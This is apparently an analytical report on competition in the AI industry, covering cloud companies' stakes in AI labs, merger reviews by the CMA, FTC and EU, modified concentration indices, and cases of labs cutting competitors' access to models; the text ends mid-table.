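Pre-installation is the easiest of these facts to track. Twice a year, a researcher could buy the best-selling phones in several countries and record which AI apps they contain, which one each button opens and how many steps it takes to change the default. They could also check whether office software is sold without its AI features, and at what price. None of this requires the companies' cooperation.

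Crawling permissions are almost as easy to track, because websites usually state them in a public file. Counting how many large sites allow Google's crawler but not those of other labs would provide the evidence that was missing in the search case. Licensing deals are harder to track because, although companies often announce them, they may leave out the price and whether the deal is exclusive.

Outsiders can also test how agents treat other businesses. The French authority built its own agents and gave them 550 shopping requests, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. Anyone could send a fixed set of requests to the leading products every few months and count how often each shop and source appears. They could also move a user's history from one agent to another and record what is lost.

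Payments for placement are mostly secret, and the court's published opinion redacts what Google pays Samsung. Surveys and web traffic data can roughly show how many people use each channel, but only the companies know how many keep a default and for how long. The most important facts about data, such as how much a lab's user data improve its models, are the hardest to observe. The comparison of Google's and Bing's queries exists because a lawsuit forced both companies to provide evidence, and an authority would need similar powers to measure the value of a lab's user data.

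## Deciding whether a cloud investor controls an AI lab

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and develop competing ones. Anyone who calculates a concentration index has to decide whether to count such an investor and the lab it invests in as one unit or two.

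Deciding whether a cloud investor controls a lab can change the measured concentration a lot. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used about 26 percent of the compute of the five leading American labs, and Anthropic used about 19 percent. The HHI is about 2,220 if they count as separate labs and about 3,220 if they count as one lab with 45 percent.

Competition authorities face a similar question when they decide whether they can review a partnership as a merger.

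### The legal tests

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the three levels of control that British law recognises. The lowest is material influence, which is the ability to affect another company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, without being able to dictate it. De facto control is the ability to determine the policy in practice. A controlling interest gives full legal control, normally through a majority of the votes. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the law treats an investor's move up a level as a new merger.

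The EU sets a higher threshold for control than the British "material influence" test. Its merger rules apply when one company gains the lasting ability to exercise decisive influence over another, through shares, contracts or any other means. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers is usually enough, but not one that only protects the value of a minority investment, such as a veto over issuing new shares. German law also covers "competitively significant influence", which is closer to the British test.

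American merger law covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, so it can apply even when the investor doesn't gain control. The 2023 Merger Guidelines describe three ways a partial stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company's decisions, compete less hard because it shares in the company's profits, or learn the company's secrets.

Votes and board seats are the traditional evidence of control. Under the CMA's guidance, a holding of more than 25 percent of the votes is likely to give material influence, because it can block some major decisions. Shares without votes don't count towards the 25 percent. Unlike directors, who vote on strategy, board observers can only attend meetings and listen.

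In AI partnerships, contracts often matter more than shares. The CMA considers agreements to supply compute, distribute models and develop products together, and asks whether they make the lab so dependent that its partner can influence or control its commercial policy. A lab with an exclusive compute contract needs its partner's permission to get chips anywhere else. A commitment to spend a minimum amount is less restrictive because the lab can still use other clouds, but it has to pay its partner that amount even if it doesn't use the chips.

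Access to a lab's models, code or sales figures can help an investor that also competes with the lab to copy its methods or anticipate its plans, but it doesn't let the investor give the lab orders.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the most detailed account of these rights. In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and internal analyses of the deals. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand confidential information for a market study. The companies sent information until September 2024, and the agency's technology staff published the report the following January.

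The study covered three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a particular right, so it isn't always clear which companies they meant. They collected no evidence from competing labs or smaller cloud companies and did not try to judge the partnerships' effect on competition.

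Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Microsoft could reportedly receive up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits. It had an observer on OpenAI's board for part of 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership between a cloud company and a lab let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

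Some of the contracts restricted the labs more directly. In at least one partnership, the lab couldn't release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or sell its direct customers a much better model than the cloud's customers could get. Several partnerships also limited what the lab could offer to other cloud companies.

The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds, which the FTC staff called circular spending. Public reports put Anthropic's commitments at at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends $3 billion of it on that company's cloud, and providing the service costs $2 billion. The investor has then spent a net $3 billion for a $4 billion stake. It also has some protection if the lab fails, because it could resell the computing capacity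 or use it itself, as one cloud company noted.

The investors also learned a lot about their partners. At least one saw customer numbers for the lab's own API and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were so broad that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

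These partnerships may also affect whether the investors build their own frontier models. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for both its partner's research and a similar effort in-house. If they acted on that view, the market lost a potential competitor, a loss that market shares don't capture. But at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a temporary arrangement until its own model was good enough to compete, which could eventually add a competitor.

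The FTC staff raised three concerns about partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. First, the cloud companies might restrict other labs' access to scarce chips, and the partnerships might concentrate skilled engineers in a few firms. Second, a lab might find it hard to leave its partner because of its contract or because its software depends on the partner's systems. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began. Third, the investors might use confidential information to compete with the labs.

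Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the parts of the study that described the partnerships but dissented from the section on these concerns. She wanted future work to examine whether contracts between AI companies restrict free speech. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and also wrote separately. He became the agency's chairman three days later, so the staff's concerns quickly lost much of their support among its leaders.

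In a blog post about the study, the FTC also raised the unanswered question of how cloud companies share information among the teams that invest in labs, run the cloud and develop models. The third concern is much weaker if the model developers can't see what the other teams know.

### Five British decisions

The CMA examined five AI deals in 2024 and early 2025. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least material influence over another and the deal is large enough. A deal is large enough if the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million in 2024) or if the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service. If the deal qualifies, the CMA asks whether it could substantially lessen competition.

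| Deal | Decision | Did it qualify as a merger? | Decisive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, but the CMA cleared it | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | The deal was too small by both measures |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
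| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

Microsoft invested only €15 million in Mistral, a French lab, for less than 1 percent of the company, and the CMA did not think their agreements made Mistral dependent on Microsoft. It reached a similar view of Google's relationship with Anthropic. It never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because that deal did not meet the size thresholds for review. So the two decisions about Anthropic don't show that Amazon and Google had equally little power over it.

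In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. The FTC staff described similar deals that year, in which Amazon hired staff from Adept and Google hired staff from Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

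When a company hires a lab's staff and licenses its technology, the deal can transfer most of the lab's ability to compete without transferring any shares, so an index based on ownership stakes doesn't record it. The CMA's approach covers deals in which a whole team moves with the right to use its earlier work. It would be harder to apply if a company hired only the lab's five best researchers.

The CMA began looking into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had reinstated Altman within days, with Microsoft's support. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry started only on 4 March 2025, the day before the decision, and that the CMA did all its substantive work in the 15 months before that.

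During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But the CMA normally has only four months to act on a completed merger. It had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, so it could now act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA considered three possible sources of that control.

The CMA first considered Microsoft's investment and its role in running OpenAI. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no right to appoint a director. It had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, which put pressure on the board, but so did most of the staff by threatening to resign. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential in these events but did not drive them.

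Microsoft's supply of compute was stronger evidence of control. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, so it could put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, the companies replaced exclusivity for new capacity with a right of first refusal for Microsoft, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft didn't meet its needs. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training, but remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API.

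Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and some influence over how OpenAI sold it. In 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple and added ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive.

During the investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. It later described the levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using those levers.

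The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. It relied particularly on new compute terms that the companies had announced only six weeks earlier, so the result might have been different under the old contract. The CMA also said that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. For a concentration index, the finding of strong influence is more useful than the finding of no merger, which depended partly on a deadline that had passed in 2019.

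### Germany and the EU

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, considered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in November 2023. It thought Microsoft had probably gained enough influence over OpenAI in 2019 for the partnership to count as a merger, but OpenAI did not then have the substantial operations in Germany that German law required for a review. The authority said it could look again if Microsoft's influence increased. In November 2024, it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was also a merger in substance, but that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the deal to be reviewed.

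The European Commission concluded by June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It then asked about the exclusivity terms under separate rules on restrictive agreements, which apply whether or not one company controls the other.

The Commission thought the Inflection deal was a merger because it gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, but seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024, in a case about two biotechnology companies, that national authorities can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves.

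Of these reviews, only the CMA's decision on Inflection reached a conclusion about the effect on competition. The others ended because of the level of control, the size of the target's local business or the limits of the authority's powers. It would therefore be a mistake to count the companies in every partnership that escaped merger control as fully independent.

### The partnerships in late 2026

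The investors' stakes and the spending commitments have grown a lot since the FTC's study. This table shows the most recent terms disclosed for each partnership. The terms for Microsoft and OpenAI date from October 2025.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27 percent | 14.6 percent, or 23.6 percent if all its notes convert | 13.4 percent |
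| Who appoints most of the lab's board | OpenAI's non-profit foundation | An independent trust | An independent trust |
| Lab's spending commitment | $250 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Exclusive cloud provider? | Only for the API | No | No |

Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent dates from OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI remained Microsoft's frontier model partner, and Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and API until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence. But Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new compute, which further weakened the evidence for control that had mattered most to the CMA. The two companies have renegotiated often, so the other terms may have changed.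 Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, notes that the OpenAI foundation appoints the board even though its 26 percent stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 percent. Microsoft could still threaten to withhold compute, but doing so would be expensive.

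Google and Amazon can't vote their shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting shares when the companies sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders and the trust hold most of the voting power in any case.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6 percent stake because it also holds notes that it can convert into more shares. It can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit it chose not to waive for the stock market listing. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the conversion price as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the note. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, so the notes gain and lose value almost as shares do. The best estimate of Amazon's interest in Anthropic's success is therefore close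 to 23.6 percent, as long as Amazon expects to be able to convert the notes.

The term "circular spending" no longer describes these partnerships well. When the FTC's report came out, Anthropic's known commitments to Amazon and Google were smaller than their investments in it. By November 2026, the two companies had invested about $51 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $231 billion on their clouds. Most of that money will have to come from customers or other investors. The commitments also last for years and apply even if Anthropic doesn't use the compute.

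Anthropic depends on cloud companies for sales as well. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these sales let the cloud companies see its prices and terms, and that the cloud companies might put their own needs first when compute is scarce. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets.

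Anthropic has several large suppliers to play against each other, and it has been adding investors. Alongside its stock market listing, it sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google and six other chip and cloud companies. Nvidia bought $10 billion of them, which is less than 1 percent of Anthropic, and Microsoft also took part. Both had invested in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, so each has now invested in two competing labs.

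Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. In late 2024, the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft that covers its cloud and AI businesses, but the agency has not brought a case against any of the three partnerships.

### Adding a partial stake to the index

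The modified HHI measures market concentration when companies own parts of each other. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop developed it in 1986 for joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended it to other partial stakes in 2000. The measure starts from the Cournot model, in which each firm's margin is its market share divided by buyers' sensitivity to price.

The reason for that result is that a firm which sells more pushes down the market price, and a large firm loses more from the lower price because it has more sales. Now suppose that Google has a share a, Anthropic has a share b, and Google receives a fraction β of Anthropic's profits. When Google expands, it also bears that fraction of Anthropic's loss from the lower price. Google therefore expands less, and its margin becomes

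Google's margin = (a + βb) / e

If the stake is silent, meaning that Google has no influence over Anthropic, Anthropic ignores Google's profits and its margin is still b / e. In the share-weighted average margin, which the HHI tracks in this model, Google now contributes a(a + βb) / e instead of a² / e. The silent stake therefore adds

increase = βab

The result is different if Google makes all of Anthropic's decisions but still receives only the fraction β of its profits. A dollar of profit at Google is then worth a full dollar to Google, and a dollar at Anthropic is worth only β. Google would therefore run Anthropic as if each dollar of its own profit counted 1/β times as much as a dollar of Anthropic's. Anthropic's margin becomes (b + a/β) / e, which adds another ab/β to the index. The total is

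increase = (β + 1/β)ab

In a full merger, β is 1 and this gives 2ab, the same as the ordinary formula. With Google's current stake, β is 0.134. At the end of 2025, the two labs' shares of compute use were 25.8 and 19.4 percent.

| Relationship between Google and Anthropic | Increase in HHI | HHI for the five labs |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | about 2,220 |
| Silent 13.4 percent stake | about 67 | about 2,290 |
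| Full merger | about 1,000 | about 3,220 |
| 13.4 percent stake with full control | about 3,800 | about 6,000 |

Full control with a small stake raises the index almost four times as much as a merger would. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would bear the full cost of holding Anthropic back to help Gemini. If it controlled Anthropic with a 13.4 percent stake, it would bear only 13.4 cents of each dollar Anthropic lost, and the other shareholders would bear the rest.

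Increasing the stake can therefore raise or lower the index. If Google doubled its stake to 26.8 percent, the increase in the index would double to about 134 for a silent stake, but fall from about 3,800 to about 2,000 with full control. The size of the stake matters much less than whether Google can influence Anthropic's decisions, which depends mostly on the contracts between them.

Most real partnerships fall between these extremes. Let λ be the weight that Anthropic gives to a dollar of Google's profit relative to a dollar of its own. The index then rises by (β + λ)ab. λ is 0 for a silent stake and 1/β, or about 7.5, for full control. The increase reaches the American threshold of 100 when λ is only about 0.07, which means that Anthropic values a dollar of Google's profit as much as seven cents of its own.

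Nobody can observe λ directly, but the contracts give some idea of it. Google has no votes in Anthropic, and Anthropic also buys compute from Google's competitors, which suggests that λ is low. The spending commitment and Google's role in selling Anthropic's models suggest that it isn't zero. An index of labs should therefore count Google and Anthropic separately, add the 67 points for the silent stake, and give the figure for a full merger as an alternative.

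For Microsoft and OpenAI, λ was probably much higher in 2023, when OpenAI could get compute only from Microsoft. It probably fell in January 2025, when the two companies relaxed that restriction, even though Microsoft kept its stake.

### Objections to the modified index

The figure for full control is not a realistic forecast. The increase grows without limit as the stake, β, approaches zero. A 1 percent stake with full control of Anthropic would add about 50,000 points, five times the maximum for an ordinary HHI. In practice, if Google sacrificed the other shareholders' profits for its own, they could sue or replace the managers. Staff could also leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

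The measure is also based on the Cournot model, which fits labs poorly. The calculation for Google and Anthropic uses shares of compute, some of which goes to research, so it is a better guide to their capacity to compete than to the prices customers pay.

Even in industries with better data, economists disagree about how well the modified index predicts prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that US air fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had the same large shareholders. Other economists reanalysed the data and found little or no effect. One difficulty is that the index includes market shares, so both the index and fares may change when an airline gains customers for reasons unrelated to its ownership.

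The modified index also captures only stakes between competitors. Amazon's own models have a small market share, so even a large stake in Anthropic adds little to the index. If Amazon had 1 percent of the market and Anthropic had 19.4 percent, a silent stake of 23.6 percent would raise the index by less than five points. The greater concern is that Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic and its rivals, which calls for a test of foreclosure. The index also leaves out the flow of confidential information.

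Nvidia, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't sell a leading model. If its stakes are silent, they add nothing to the index, because each lab still has reason to compete as hard as before. But if Nvidia could influence both labs, perhaps by deciding which gets scarce chips first, the index should rise even though neither lab owns any part of the other.

The index also takes the labs' market shares as given, although the investments helped create them. Without money and chips from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might have been much smaller, and the market might have had one fewer strong competitor. The investments should be compared with the funding Anthropic could otherwise have found. In 2023 it might have had few alternatives on that scale, but by late 2026 it could raise tens of billions of dollars from the public.

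## Testing whether an integrated firm can and would shut out rivals

Amazon, Google and SpaceX all rent chips to Anthropic and develop models that compete with Anthropic's. A company in that position could gain by refusing to supply its competitor or by supplying it badly. Authorities have to weigh this risk against the benefits of letting one company work at several stages of the supply chain.

### Why integration can help

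The best-known benefit of integration is that it removes a double margin. Suppose a lab's model costs $2 per unit to run, and a software company builds an application on it at no further cost. Customers buy 8 million units at a price of $2 and a million fewer for each extra dollar. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the lab charges $6, the software company charges $8, and customers buy 2 million units. Together the companies earn $12 million. If they merge, their most profitable price is $6. Customers then buy 4 million units and the merged company earns $16 million, so the companies and their customers both gain.

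A contract can sometimes lead to the same price as a merger. If the lab charged a fixed annual fee and supplied each unit at cost, the software company would also choose a price of $6. An authority should therefore ask whether a merger would achieve anything the companies could not achieve by contract.

Integration can also increase investment. A software company that spends money adapting a model to its customers must pay the lab for every extra request that results, so it keeps only part of the gain and invests too little. An integrated company has more reason to invest because it keeps the whole gain.

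In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive supply chain as one with several rivals at each layer and no company operating in more than one layer. This standard is too strict, because it would rule out the benefits of vertical integration even where rivals had plenty of other suppliers.

### Ability, incentive and effect

The European Commission and the CMA normally divide the question of foreclosure into three parts, and the American guidelines cover similar ground:

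1. **Ability.** Could the company harm its rivals by restricting something they need? It could not if they had good alternatives.
2. **Incentive.** Would it gain more from the customers its rivals lose than it gives up in sales to those rivals?
3. **Effect.** Would competition suffer, so that customers pay more or get a worse product? Harm to one rival is not enough if several others remain.

An integrated firm can restrict rivals in several ways. Refusing to supply an input is the easiest to see. A supplier can also raise the price, as the CMA found Microsoft had sometimes done with its software for AWS and Google. A cloud company can give a rival slower service or deliver its new chips later, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary shortage. A company that controls a route to users can keep rivals from reaching them, as Google did with its exclusive search contracts.

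An integrated firm can also weaken a rival by using the rival's confidential information, even if it supplies everything the rival orders. A lab that expects its cloud provider to study its sales figures and copy its plans has less reason to invest in those plans.

### Working out the incentive

Suppose a cloud company earns $2 on each unit of compute it supplies to a rival lab, and $6 on each unit it sells through its own model. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $2 on every unit it supplied, but gains $6 on each unit that the rival's customers buy through its own model instead. Cutting the rival off is therefore profitable if more than a third (2/6) of the rival's lost sales move to the cloud company's model.

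If the cloud company owns 15 percent of the rival, which earns $5 per unit, it also loses 15 percent of that $5, or $0.75, on each unit the rival no longer sells. The threshold therefore rises to 2.75/6, or 46 percent. A silent stake in a competitor raises the modified HHI, but here it gives the cloud company less reason to shut the rival out, because the cloud company bears part of the rival's lost profit.

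The threshold also depends on whether the rival can move to another cloud. If moving lets the rival keep half its customers, the cloud company still loses $2 on every unit but has only half as many customers to win, so two-thirds of those who leave the rival would have to choose its model. If the rival can keep more than two-thirds of its customers, cutting it off can't be profitable.

A shortage of compute has the opposite effect. If the cloud is full and another customer would pay the same for the freed chips, the cloud company doesn't lose the $2. It earns $4 more on each unit it uses for its own model instead of renting out.

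| Situation | Threshold with no stake (percent) | Threshold with a 15 percent stake (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has no other cloud | 33 | 46 |
| The rival keeps half its customers by moving | 67 | 79 |
| The rival has no other cloud, and others would rent the freed chips | Any gain in customers is enough | 19 |

The danger that a cloud company will shut out a rival AI developer is greatest when compute is scarce, because the rival then struggles to find another supplier while the cloud company can easily find another customer. Long contracts reduce this danger if breaking them is expensive.

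Degrading a rival's service can be profitable even when cutting it off completely isn't. Suppose the cloud company slows the rival's service enough to drive away a tenth of its customers, but not enough to make the rival move to another cloud. The cloud company loses $2 per customer only on that tenth, so the threshold returns to a third, even though the rival could have kept half its customers by moving.

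### A model of discrimination through service quality

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models this possibility. One lab sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application, which competes with applications that other companies build on the same AI model. The quality of each application depends on its developer's own work and on the service the developer gets from the lab, such as speed and the amount of text it can process. The lab decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals. The rivals are identical, and each decides whether to enter the market after seeing the lab's terms.

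Worse service for rivals sends some of their users to the lab's application. It also makes some rivals leave, and the lab loses what they paid for access. The difference in service quality that maximises the lab's profit is

gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η / q] / γ

The first term in the brackets is the gain from winning users. α is how much an application's quality depends on the lab's service, m is the lab's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The second term is the lost access revenue. Each rival pays p and enters with probability ρ. η measures how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality of service rivals get, from 0 to 1. Dividing by γ accounts for the cost of providing better service.

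The gap therefore widens when the lab's own application is more profitable, and narrows when selling access earns the lab more or rivals leave more readily. This part of the result is convincing and doesn't depend much on the exact equations. But each rival in the model pays a flat fee, while labs charge mostly by the token. A lab that bills by the token loses revenue as soon as a rival's users leave, even if the rival stays, so the model understates how much discrimination costs the lab.

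The numbers are much weaker, because the stated assumptions don't produce them. Besanson reports gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, and describes them as a comparison of risks under those assumptions rather than estimates. For Google, α is 0.8, m is 0.4 and there are 20 rivals, so the first term can't exceed 0.084 whatever Google's share. The second term is at least 0.0375 and γ is 1, so the gap can't exceed 0.05. If we also solve for q, as the model requires, the gap becomes negative, which means Google would serve its rivals better than itself.

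The ranking is no more reliable. Besanson attributes it mainly to margins and to how many products each company has integrated with its models, but the formula contains no measure of integration. OpenAI's assumed margin is higher than Google's, so at equal market shares the formula gives OpenAI the larger gap.

The model also assumes a single supplier, though by one estimate that Besanson cites, Anthropic had 32 percent of businesses' use of model APIs, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. A developer whose software can send each request to any of the three has less to fear from one lab. The model covers such switching only through η, which combines developers that move to another lab with those that close down, even though users lose an application only when the developer closes down. Besanson accepts that the model applies best to products that depend on one lab's particular features,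 and leaves competition between several labs for later work.

An extension covers labs that keep their strongest model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at cybersecurity than the model it sold to everyone. Withholding a model can give a lab's own products a more lasting advantage than giving rivals slow service does, because rivals can't make up for the missing model with better engineering. But withholding can also protect the public from a dangerous capability. Besanson proposes checking whether the lab publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a similar need and sets conditions for a wider release. Anthropic's programme passed these checks, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

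### When integration leaves users better off

The model of service quality concerns harm to other companies' applications. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) instead examines how integration affects the application that a lab takes over. Its economic model has two periods. In the first, only one lab's AI model is available, and an application company pays the lab a fee for each use and chooses how much to spend on adapting the AI model. In the second, a new lab offers an alternative. Experience with the first AI model makes further work on it cheaper, while the tools and information the first lab has published make the new lab's model easier to adopt.

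Integration removes the fee between the lab and the application company, but it also commits the application to the first lab's model. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, if experience has no effect on costs, integration doubles the application's quality in the first period, from 3.1 to 6.3 on the paper's scale. In the second period, integration lowers quality from 14.1 to 6.3, because an independent company would have switched to the newcomer's model.

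With the same values, the result reverses and users as a whole gain from integration if first-period experience cuts the cost of adapting the same model by more than about half. Integration also helps if the application company would have stayed with the first lab anyway, because users then lose no choice they would have used.

Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable. If the newcomer's model were clearly better, users would lose more by being tied to the old one. They also find that welfare is higher when an integrated company can use the newcomer's model for some of its work. Microsoft's Copilot has offered Anthropic's Claude as well as OpenAI's models, so it is closer to this case than to a complete tie. An authority reviewing a merger between a lab and an application company should therefore ask whether the application will keep access to other labs'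 models.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Whether a merger leads to a cutoff may not be up to the merging companies. Two coding tools have each faced losing access to a lab's models because of who was buying the tool.

In spring 2025, OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The American Bazaar reported that when Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, competing tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access on the first day, but Windsurf did not. In early June, Anthropic also cut most of Windsurf's direct supply of older Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reports of the purchase were the main reason: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

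Windsurf had partial substitutes. It discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*, and users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that the OpenAI deal then collapsed, partly because Microsoft's rights in OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Fear of a partner's access to confidential information can therefore stop a deal before any misuse occurs. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reports that Cognition, the company behind Devin, bought Windsurf in July and that Anthropic restored direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 within weeks of the cut-off.

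The return of access after the change of buyer supports Kaplan's account that ownership mattered more than compute. Cognition's products also compete with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic seems to have been unwilling to supply a rival lab rather than a rival application. The effect on competition is unclear because we don't know how fast Windsurf would have grown with Claude. SiliconANGLE (2025) put its annualised sales at $82 million in July, with revenue from large customers doubling every quarter.

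SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day and said it would not provide its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also had a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership, which helps explain the timing.

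These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. The strength of that motive depends on how many programmers would move to Codex and become OpenAI's direct customers, and how many would stay with Cursor and use another lab's model, which would bring OpenAI nothing. OpenAI may have had both motives, and we can't tell from its statement which mattered more.

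Losing its direct supply of OpenAI models would make Cursor worse, but programmers could still use other models there and, with some limits, OpenAI's. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that every Cursor plan already included Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released together in July. Programmers can also connect their own OpenAI accounts, although these don't work with Cursor's automatic code completion or its cloud agents, according to the Korean news report *커서는 11월 12일 오픈AI 모델 끊기고, 코덱스는 월 20달러에 GPT-6.1 쓴다* (송, 2026).

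In both episodes, a lab withdrew supply because a competitor was taking over its customer. So a merger can cause users to lose access to rival models even when the merged company wants to keep offering them.

### Chips and competitors' clouds

There is less public evidence about who gets chips. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products with "preferential access to compute". Her concern is not a finding that any company has done this.

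Labs' purchases of compute from their competitors are some evidence against complete foreclosure. The suppliers evidently expect to earn more from serving a competitor than from turning it away. But a contract for a large number of chips doesn't show that the competitor gets the newest ones at the same time as the supplier's own lab. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so its experience is weak evidence about a smaller lab that has only one.

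A decline in service can have innocent causes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version had worsened, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to its stronger models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that ordinary shortages or a change in what developers asked the model to do could have produced the same pattern, and treats the episode as a hypothesis to test.

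### Findings, allegations and open investigations

The evidence in these cases differs a lot in strength:

| Case | Form of restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search contracts | Keeping rivals from users | A court found them illegal; Google is appealing |
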